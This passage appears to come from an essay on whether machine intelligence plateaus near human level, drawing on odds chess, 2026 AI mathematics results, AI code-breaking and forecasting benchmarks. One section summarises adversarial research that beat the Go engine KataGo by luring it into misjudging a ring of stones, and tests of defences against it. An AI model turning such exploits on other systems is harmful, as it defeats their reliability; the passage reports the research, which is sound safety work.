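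We can't learn much about the remaining room for improvement from whether a curve flattens or shoots up until we know what its vertical axis measures. The engine's score against a grandmaster, shown in the third column, rises by 41 percentage points in the first decade and by less than one in the third decade. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that chess skill reaches its limit a little above the human level. Chollet's comparison with making a ball rounder fits that column well but fits the second column very badly. It helps to ask what the extra skill can achieve.

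### Games without a piece

One way to measure how far chess engines have passed the best players is to make the engine start with fewer pieces. An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if the opponent will find the best reply, so when it starts a knight down, it rates the position as lost and has little basis for choosing between losing moves. Volunteers have trained networks specially for such positions for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. These versions keep the game complicated or closed, so the opponent struggles to turn the extra piece into a win and eventually makes mistakes.

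In fast games, the chess program Leela can beat or draw with the best players in the world even when it starts without one of its pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the versions of Leela made for such games on his home computers, describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In the last match, with three minutes each and two extra seconds a move, Leela started without a rook and won 9.5–4.5. It had already won a blitz match 14–2 without a knight and drawn an even faster match without its queen.

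In March 2026 Kaufman offered a prize to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without only a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest speed allowed, three minutes plus one second a move. Only one, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20–14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

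More thinking time helps the human a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 of 18 knight-odds games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each and ten seconds a move. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin did much better in a knight-odds match in January 2025, played as classical chess, where a game can last for hours. Kaufman reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game to play, so he could no longer lose the match.

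*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes the latest classical results, from an event in November 2025. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed in up to a dozen games at once. Starting without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 155 Elo points. Since its opponents had an average rating of 2166, Leela performed at about 2321, the level of a strong master. This rating comes from games against people, so it avoids the problem of separate rating pools. Starting without a knight, Leela won both its games, one against an international master rated 2463.

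Two games are very little evidence, but Kaufman also draws on earlier ones. He estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, to break even at knight odds in classical chess. A decade earlier, the best engines could barely give a knight to players rated 2100. The rating of the people they could give a knight to therefore rose by about 500 points, while engines seemed to be gaining a few dozen points at a time against one another.

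These games also show the limits of skill. A side that starts a queen down loses against perfect play, and Ord lists unbalanced games among the things that would defeat even an optimal reasoner. Leela wins because people make mistakes, and they make fewer when they have more time. Everyone who beat it in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by the chess site Lichess. Chess gives a rough measure of how much strength thought can make up for, which Cegłowski's example of Einstein and the cat does not. At present, superhuman play can make up for about a knight against a strong grandmaster with hours to think, and for more than a rook if the grandmaster has three minutes.

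### Where chess has a ceiling

Parts of chess are solved, as tic-tac-toe is. Researchers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. They started from all the possible checkmates and worked backwards, marking each position as won, drawn or lost according to the positions it can lead to. A program that looks up its moves in the resulting tables plays these endgames perfectly, far better than humans do, and no future machine, however intelligent, will get a better result from them.

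People play far below this ceiling. Some of the wins in the tables take more than 500 moves against the best defence, and grandmasters who play through them can seldom explain the purpose of most of the moves. Deutsch could reply that the tables contain only results, so there is no explanation to understand. That may be right, but a player can still win by following the tables.

Engines are probably approaching a ceiling in standard chess. Most experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. On CCRL's blitz list, Stockfish 17.1 drew 75% of its games, and Reckless, an engine a few places below, drew 90%. A perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistake, so if the top engines rarely make one, even perfect play would not score much better against them. Kaufman expects the odds versions to keep improving much faster than engines can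 in standard chess. Standard chess is therefore probably an example of AI nearing a plateau, but one roughly a thousand rating points above the world's best player.

### People who play with an engine

Some people object that it is unfair to compare a person with an engine, because a person can use an engine too. They argue that a person with an engine will always play at least as well as the engine alone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about people aided by AI in other fields.

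In 1998, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult an engine during the games. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without engines a month earlier. The engines caught the tactical oversights that would normally have decided the games, which removed most of Kasparov's advantage.

For some years afterwards, people could still add something to an engine's play. In 2005 the German correspondence player Arno Nickel beat Hydra, the strongest chess machine of its day, with two wins and a draw in games that lasted months. Nickel used other engines, and could hardly have beaten Hydra without them, since his rating in ordinary chess never got above 2128. But he had time to compare engines and to examine the long-term plans that programs then judged badly. Later, the Italian player Eros Riccio won 14 championships in a row on a correspondence server that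 allows engines. His rivals could use engines too, so he was probably getting more out of his, although better hardware or more patience might explain part of it.

People can now add much less to an engine's play. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines, almost all games end in draws. A person can improve on the engine only by overruling it, and a player rated hundreds of points lower will usually be wrong to do so.

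The claim is still true in a weak form, because anyone teamed with an engine can match it by doing little more than copying its moves. Even copying takes time, though. Leela spent between one and two seconds on a move in the 2026 blitz challenge, and a person who stopped to check each suggestion would soon run out of time.

### The blind spot in Go

An engine can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an amateur would not. The clearest case is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The program plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the program captures it. Human experts learned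 the method and beat superhuman engines without computer help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, KataGo's developer had trained it on positions like those the original attacker exploited. The new version never lost to that attacker, but the researchers retrained the attacker with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it then won 92% of its games. For the second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A new attacker still won 81% of games against the final version, though only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. For the third, they built an engine on a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker.

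The defences made attacks harder, and a person who does not know the trick still has no chance against KataGo. But DeepMind defines superintelligence as reliably outperforming experts, and an engine that any informed expert can beat does not meet that definition even in its one field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to keep weak spots like this, and so far the evidence from Go supports them.

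### Why other fields may differ

Chess is unusually easy to practise because its rules are exact, a game on a computer is a real game of chess, and every game has an indisputable result. An engine can play more games in a day than a grandmaster plays in a lifetime, for little more than the cost of electricity. Stockfish 19's developers trained its neural network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by one of Leela's networks. No company could collect hundreds of billions of lawsuits or clinical trials, and many of their results would take years to arrive. The record in chess is therefore strong evidence that thinking has no inherent limit at the human level, but much weaker evidence that machines will get as far ahead in fields where practice is slow and expensive.

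Superhuman chess programs have also given their owners no power outside the game. They changed how professionals prepare and made cheating easier, but the human championship continues, and the press still reports on a rating list headed by Carlsen. A skill this narrow could hardly have done more, however strong the programs became. To learn what extra intelligence is worth elsewhere, we need to look at problems that matter for their own sake.

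## What AI proved in mathematics in 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems that mathematicians had left open. Mathematics is a harder test of the ceiling claim than chess, because many of the ablest people of every generation have worked on it, building on earlier proofs. If the best human thinking were close to the best possible, most of the famous problems they left open would be beyond any mind.

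An AI's solution to an open problem shows that there was room to do better than the best mathematicians, because a solution existed and they had missed it. People might still have found one eventually without AI.

### How a computer checks a proof

Many of these results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Each step in a Lean proof has to follow by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few axioms. A small program called the kernel checks every step in the same way, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

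A Lean proof can still mislead people if the code proves something other than what they think. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about AI-written Lean proofs. He asks whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians had in mind, whether Lean can compile the code without errors, whether the code proves exactly that theorem and not a different one, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. A proof that passes all four checks is more certain than most published papers, which a few referees check by hand.

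### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A formula called the logarithmic integral gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the formula's error always stays small, at most about 550 at one million. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He conjectured that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

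On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found after months of work. Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and Claude then got far ahead of him. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper, because a written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages.

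Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. The maintainers of Lean's mathematical library reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria, and they certified it as correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check with a second, independently written kernel, which found no errors in about 1.5 million declarations. Rubinstein also checked a version that appeared five days after the original and, at 76,000 lines, was less than a two-hundredth as long.

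Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. Rubinstein's own guide to it, a 265-page draft written with AI's help, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to attempt the same problem. The model failed but improved a bound on a related question. Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Both statements were reasonable in August, but one model's failure turned out to be poor evidence of a limit on what AI could prove.

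### Navier–Stokes and the October batch

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported on September 8 that OpenAI had found a blowup, using 10,000 AI agents that its mathematicians directed. Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reported how long the work took. The computing cost millions of dollars.

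An important idea came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had devised the unconventional approach that both OpenAI and a rival team, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, used. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, according to ChatSlide's *OpenAI Cracked Navier-Stokes. Next Target*, which relays an interview in Quanta. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the rival team's method, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI released both a Lean proof and a written proof, but Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two do not correspond. The Lean check therefore establishes the theorem but does not show that the written argument is correct.

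On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore had almost no guidance beyond the choice of problems. The manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of the problems, or 9.3%. The checking was less thorough than for the Riemann hypothesis. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error. According to Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and many of those were still waiting for his full set of tests in mid-November.

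The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computation problems require, wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if the proofs held up, his field had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades.

### A limit that was not there

Suppose a host has many conditions for a guest list, each of the form "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or invite Carol", and must meet at least one part of each. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions. With *n* possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows.

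Better methods existed, but all of them still took exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that this was unavoidable because every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Researchers then used this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that many other problems had no fast solution either.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, with a Lean proof, and Anthropic posted its own soon after. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that a research version of Claude found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output (very roughly ten million words). Researchers then helped improve the presentation.

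Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its main factor is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) replaces the fixed *c*, and it shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as *n* grows. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, it is still 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰.

The limit that theorists had assumed does not exist, but its removal has brought no practical benefit so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The method also gives nothing new for related problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

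How people responded matters more to the ceiling claim than the running time does. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. People could therefore understand the idea, as David Deutsch would expect, but specialists had missed it for 27 years.

### A limit that turned out to be exact

Other results from the same months established real limits. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) by the method taught in school takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. By 2024, people had lowered it to about 2.37, and many experts expected that it could eventually reach 2.

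OpenAI's October batch included a method with an exponent of 9/4. On November 24 the company released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 2.25. Here are the numbers of operations for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors:

| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
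| Best human result | 2.37 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI's method, now proved to be the limit | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many experts had hoped for | 2 | 0.1 billion |

Researchers can rarely measure the room for improvement this exactly. People had lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication by 0.63 out of a possible 0.75, or 84%. The AI lowered it by the remaining 0.12, and no intelligence can lower it further. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, so this also limits one way of making AI more efficient, though better hardware and smaller constant factors can still make the multiplication faster.

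In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Scott Aaronson (2026), who works on the theory of computation, also describes OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method had stood since the 1960s. OpenAI found one that needs fewer arithmetic steps for very large inputs and proved that hardly any further improvement is possible. Aaronson was more surprised by the proof of this limit than by the faster method.

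AI sometimes improved on methods that were already close to the best possible. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest network that connects a set of points, such as towns that need cables. Any method for finding one has to read the whole input, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the input's size. The best earlier method that used no randomness exceeded this minimum only by a factor that stays below five for any input that could physically exist. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor, using ideas that came almost entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The problem had been open for decades, but the practical gain from solving it is tiny.

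### VP ≠ VNP and the question that remains

For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 matrix, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. This conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP is a class of formulas that such calculations can evaluate efficiently, and VNP is a class that contains VP and also includes the permanent.

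Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on November 23. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps required grows at least as fast as *n* raised to a power proportional to the cube root of log *n*. That power keeps growing, so no fixed power of *n* is enough. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, and no one has ruled out much faster ones.

According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, with researchers helping on presentation. No mathematician had read through the proof when the company released it, so the assurance that it was correct came from Lean. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof uses almost none of the approach based on advanced geometry that researchers had spent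 years developing. One of its main steps, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", is diagonalization, which builds an object that differs from every entry in a list.

P versus NP is the same kind of question for ordinary computer programs, and it remains open. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, anyone can quickly check a guest list against the host's conditions, but nobody knows a reliably fast way to find a list that meets them. Most experts believe that P and NP differ. If they do, some searches will stay hard in the worst case for any machine.

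After the November results, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he argues that a proof would have to rule out every efficient method, including every setting of every neural network. A reader replied that proving the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres also required ruling out infinitely many arrangements, and mathematicians eventually did so.

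The matrix multiplication result weakens Fortnow's argument too, because it rules out every faster arithmetic method. Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than resolving P versus NP. But arithmetic methods are a far narrower class than all programs. Fortnow also has a record of underestimating AI, as he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). In 2022 he thought a system that could fill in the details of his proofs was a long way off.

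### Measured against a whole research field

By DeepMind's standard, a superintelligence can achieve more on a problem in about one year than a whole research field can in ten. Several of these results meet that standard when measured in calendar time. Alpöge and Claude took months to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists had failed to prove in the 16 years since 2010. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours put in a total of 880,000 hours, or about 440 human working years.

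The bar also assumes about 300,000 years of expert work, far more than any of these problems has received. A thousand people working full time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 would have put in only 167,000 years. Nobody knows what mathematicians could achieve if the whole field worked only on one problem, so outperforming them as they actually divide their work is a weaker achievement than DeepMind's definition requires.

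The definition also requires reliability across virtually all problems, and OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 90% of those it tried. Human experts hadn't solved those problems either, and most of the attempts consisted of one prompt, but a tie on nine problems out of ten is not reliable superiority. People also chose the problems, and an expert guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis for months. AI has surpassed what the whole profession had managed on some of its most famous problems, but it has not met DeepMind's definition even within mathematics.

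### Proofs are easy to check

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others brought forward their forecasts for AI in general after these results. One objection to doing so is that mathematics is unusually easy to train for. A company can have a model write thousands of proofs, check them all with Lean instead of human graders, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. Most work is more open-ended. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and even then people may disagree about whether the plan was the reason.

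This objection is largely right about the speed of progress, but automatic checking doesn't explain everything. Lean can verify a finished proof, but not whether an unfinished idea is promising. There were no successful proofs of the Riemann hypothesis to train a model on, so Claude had to apply what it had learned from easier problems to one harder than any people had solved. That ability might help in other fields, though success in mathematics alone can't establish how far it extends.

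Mathematics has an open-ended side too, since a good proof should also explain why its theorem is true, and AI has done worse at this. In August, Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written" in an interview with Quanta Magazine. Mathematicians made similar complaints about OpenAI's October papers. Fortnow replies in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that people's first versions are often messy too, and that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model did. Still, the contrast within a single field fits the objection well, because the models are strongest at the part of the job that a computer can grade.

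### From proofs to broken codes

Much valuable work, such as writing fast programs and breaking codes, is easy to check. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to prevent forgery even by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computing to find the attack.

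The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

HAWK was not yet in use, so the discovery mainly kept people from adopting a weak standard. Someone who found such a flaw in a widely used scheme and kept it secret could read or forge other people's messages. But skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee the ability to do this. At the end of November, Anthropic announced an attack on another encryption method, also little used. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the attack would require a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

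## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of a human-level ceiling

Most work is messier than chess or mathematics, where a computer can check the results. In April 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that they did not expect AI to get far ahead of people at two messier tasks, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Unlike most versions of the ceiling claim, these predictions are specific enough for evidence to prove them wrong, and researchers have since run experiments that come close to testing both.

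### Power and tools

The essay is best known for arguing that new technology takes decades to spread, but it also contains an argument about superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan think the right thing to measure is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do. In that sense, modern people are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

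Kapoor and Narayanan treat AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think that people can limit how much power AI systems get, and that better tools will keep raising human ability too.

It is fair to count tools as part of human ability, but comparing AI with people who use AI can't show whether AI has a human-level ceiling. Just as a player can match a chess engine by copying its moves, people could match an AI system far better than any expert at medicine or law by copying its answers. AI would then be no smarter than people with AI, even though the people added nothing. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan seems to envisage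 AI that could eventually run a whole company without human input. An owner who approved whatever such a system proposed would still have power but would be leaving the thinking to the system.

Kapoor and Narayanan think chess is an exception, where machines win because the game rewards very fast calculation, which most work does not. Where speed matters elsewhere, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. In a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan sorts tasks by what limits people: a lack of computation in chess, something intrinsic to the task in writing, and a lack of knowledge in medical research. Since then, AI has also done things in mathematics that the best people could not. This is consistent with the essay, which predicted that such exceptions would be few, rather than limited to chess.

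### The two predictions

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident in this prediction when the humans work in teams, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

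Kapoor and Narayanan's reason is irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance in the events themselves. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still can't reliably predict the next toss. They think this error is high in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion, and that trained people are already close to the limit it sets.

Unlike the general argument about people with AI, these predictions could be proven wrong, because they allow people only simple tools. They also matter for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can control AI much more easily if it is not meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and especially if it has no superhuman ability to persuade.

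The essay cites a 2020 study led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik as evidence that people are near the limit. In that study, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using thousands of facts that researchers had collected about each family since the child's birth. The best predictions explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and much less of the variation in outcomes such as eviction. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

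The study shows that complex algorithms did little to improve predictions from those data, but other data might have helped more. Narayanan and Salganik (2020) asked in *Limits to prediction*, the introduction to a Princeton course, whether everything is predictable with enough data and powerful algorithms. A survey can't record, for example, that a teacher will take an interest in a child the following year. Some of the error that looks irreducible may therefore come from unmeasured factors.

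### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather is the clearest example of irreducible error, because physicists know the equations that govern it but can't measure the whole atmosphere exactly. Every forecast therefore starts with small errors that grow.

Suppose the error doubles every two days. If *e* is the error at the start and *E* is the largest error that still leaves a useful forecast, the forecast lasts for

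$$T = 2 \log_2 \frac{E}{e} \text{ days}$$

If *E* is 32 times *e*, the error can double five times, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Halving the initial error allows one more doubling, which adds two days. Adding 30 days would require an initial error 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times smaller. That would take enormous resources, but there would be no absolute limit on how far ahead one could forecast.

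The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is such a point. Errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. A thunderstorm can form within an hour or so, while a continent-sized weather system takes days. Errors in the smallest features soon spoil the forecast of slightly larger ones, and so on up to the largest.

A simplified version of the calculation starts from the assumption that errors in features 2,000 km across take five days to spoil the forecast of the largest weather systems. A standard theory of turbulence implies that each time the feature size halves, errors take about 0.63 times as long to spread to the next larger size.

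| Smallest features that forecasters measure perfectly | Useful length of forecast |
|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 5.0 days |
| 2,000 km | 8.1 days |
| 1,000 km | 10.1 days |
| 500 km | 11.4 days |
| 2 km | 13.5 days |
| Any smaller size | 13.5 days |

The steps get shorter so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

$$5 \times (1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

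Lorenz estimated that the largest weather systems can be predicted at most a little over two weeks ahead. If he was right, no intelligence will ever be able to forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day a month away, however good its instruments.

Even where a limit exists, experts may not have reached it. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in Nature in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP reported in November. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model had predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

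The official forecasts come from trained people who can consult the best available models, and the center has used AI models since June 2025. They have far more than simple tools, yet AI alone predicted hurricane paths more accurately. This weakens the reasoning behind the prediction about politics, because experts in a field with a great deal of irreducible error still had room to improve. It doesn't refute the prediction itself, since hurricanes and elections are different forecasting problems.

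The two-week limit is now in some doubt. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim searched for the small changes to the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, that would have given the best forecasts for 2020. With those changes, its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search required knowing the weather that followed.

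The result may also reflect GraphCast's behavior more than the atmosphere's. The same changes that reduced GraphCast's ten-day errors by 86% reduced a second AI model's errors by at most 21%. Selz and Craig had already found, in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), that the AI model they tested did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Lorenz's limit depends on that growth, so a model without it may make the weather look more predictable than it is.

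### How forecasters keep score

In forecasting tournaments, people and programs give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are clear. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a football team has a 60% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 60% and has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Someone who knows nothing about football says 50% and always scores 0.25. On a question like this, knowing the exact odds improves the expected score by only 0.01, and even a more intelligent forecaster could not improve it further without new information about the match.

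The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, gives scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the 0.081 was irreducible error, because real questions vary in difficulty and nobody knows the true probability of each event. We could therefore detect a ceiling in political forecasting only indirectly, by seeing the best forecasters of every kind stop improving at about the same level.

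### From a 20-point gap to a tie

The forecasting website Metaculus compares teams of people and bots directly. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot-makers competed on 348 questions, and Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 96 of them. Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, reported that the professionals clearly beat a team of the ten best bots, by 20 points per question.

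For a yes-or-no question, the lead is

$$100 \times \ln \frac{p_{\text{people}}}{p_{\text{bots}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what then happened. A lead of 20 points is like saying 61% when the other team says 50% and turning out to be right.

By spring 2026 the gap between bots and professionals had almost closed. That round had 173 bots and 297 questions, and Metaculus again gave about a third of the questions to ten professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, Ben Wilson reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the next round, which covered questions from May to August. That lead is equivalent to forecasting 50.13% instead of 50%, and Wilson calls it a statistical tie.

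Two teams can tie on about a hundred questions even if one is more skilled. Wilson and Bash calculated that equally good teams would produce a lead as large as the one in 2025 only about once in 100,000 times, which implies a standard error of roughly 4.5 points. If the summer 2026 round was about as noisy, either team could have been up to nine points better despite the tie. The results are too imprecise to show whether the bots have pulled slightly ahead since spring or stopped improving.

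Bots have done better against individuals. A program from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. In September, AI systems took the top two places, and AFP reported that this was the first win by an AI.

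The Cup has only about fifty questions, though, so luck matters a great deal. Partway through the summer, only two of the spring top ten were in the top ten again. The winners had also beaten people who mostly competed alone, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan were most confident about teams.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters. This was much sooner than the statistician Nate Silver had expected. In a podcast cited in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, he predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. A commenter on that post objected that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters.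 A group's median usually beats most of its members, so this makes the test harder for AI.

On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and can score well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster had beaten the price. Of the 527 that ForecastBench had tested by August, at least 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean only that both stay close to the market price.

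A start-up founder told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is compatible with Dominus's result, because a program can look through hundreds of markets and bet only where the price seems wrong. The founder did not expect to repeat the gain, because the program had already taken most of the easy money.

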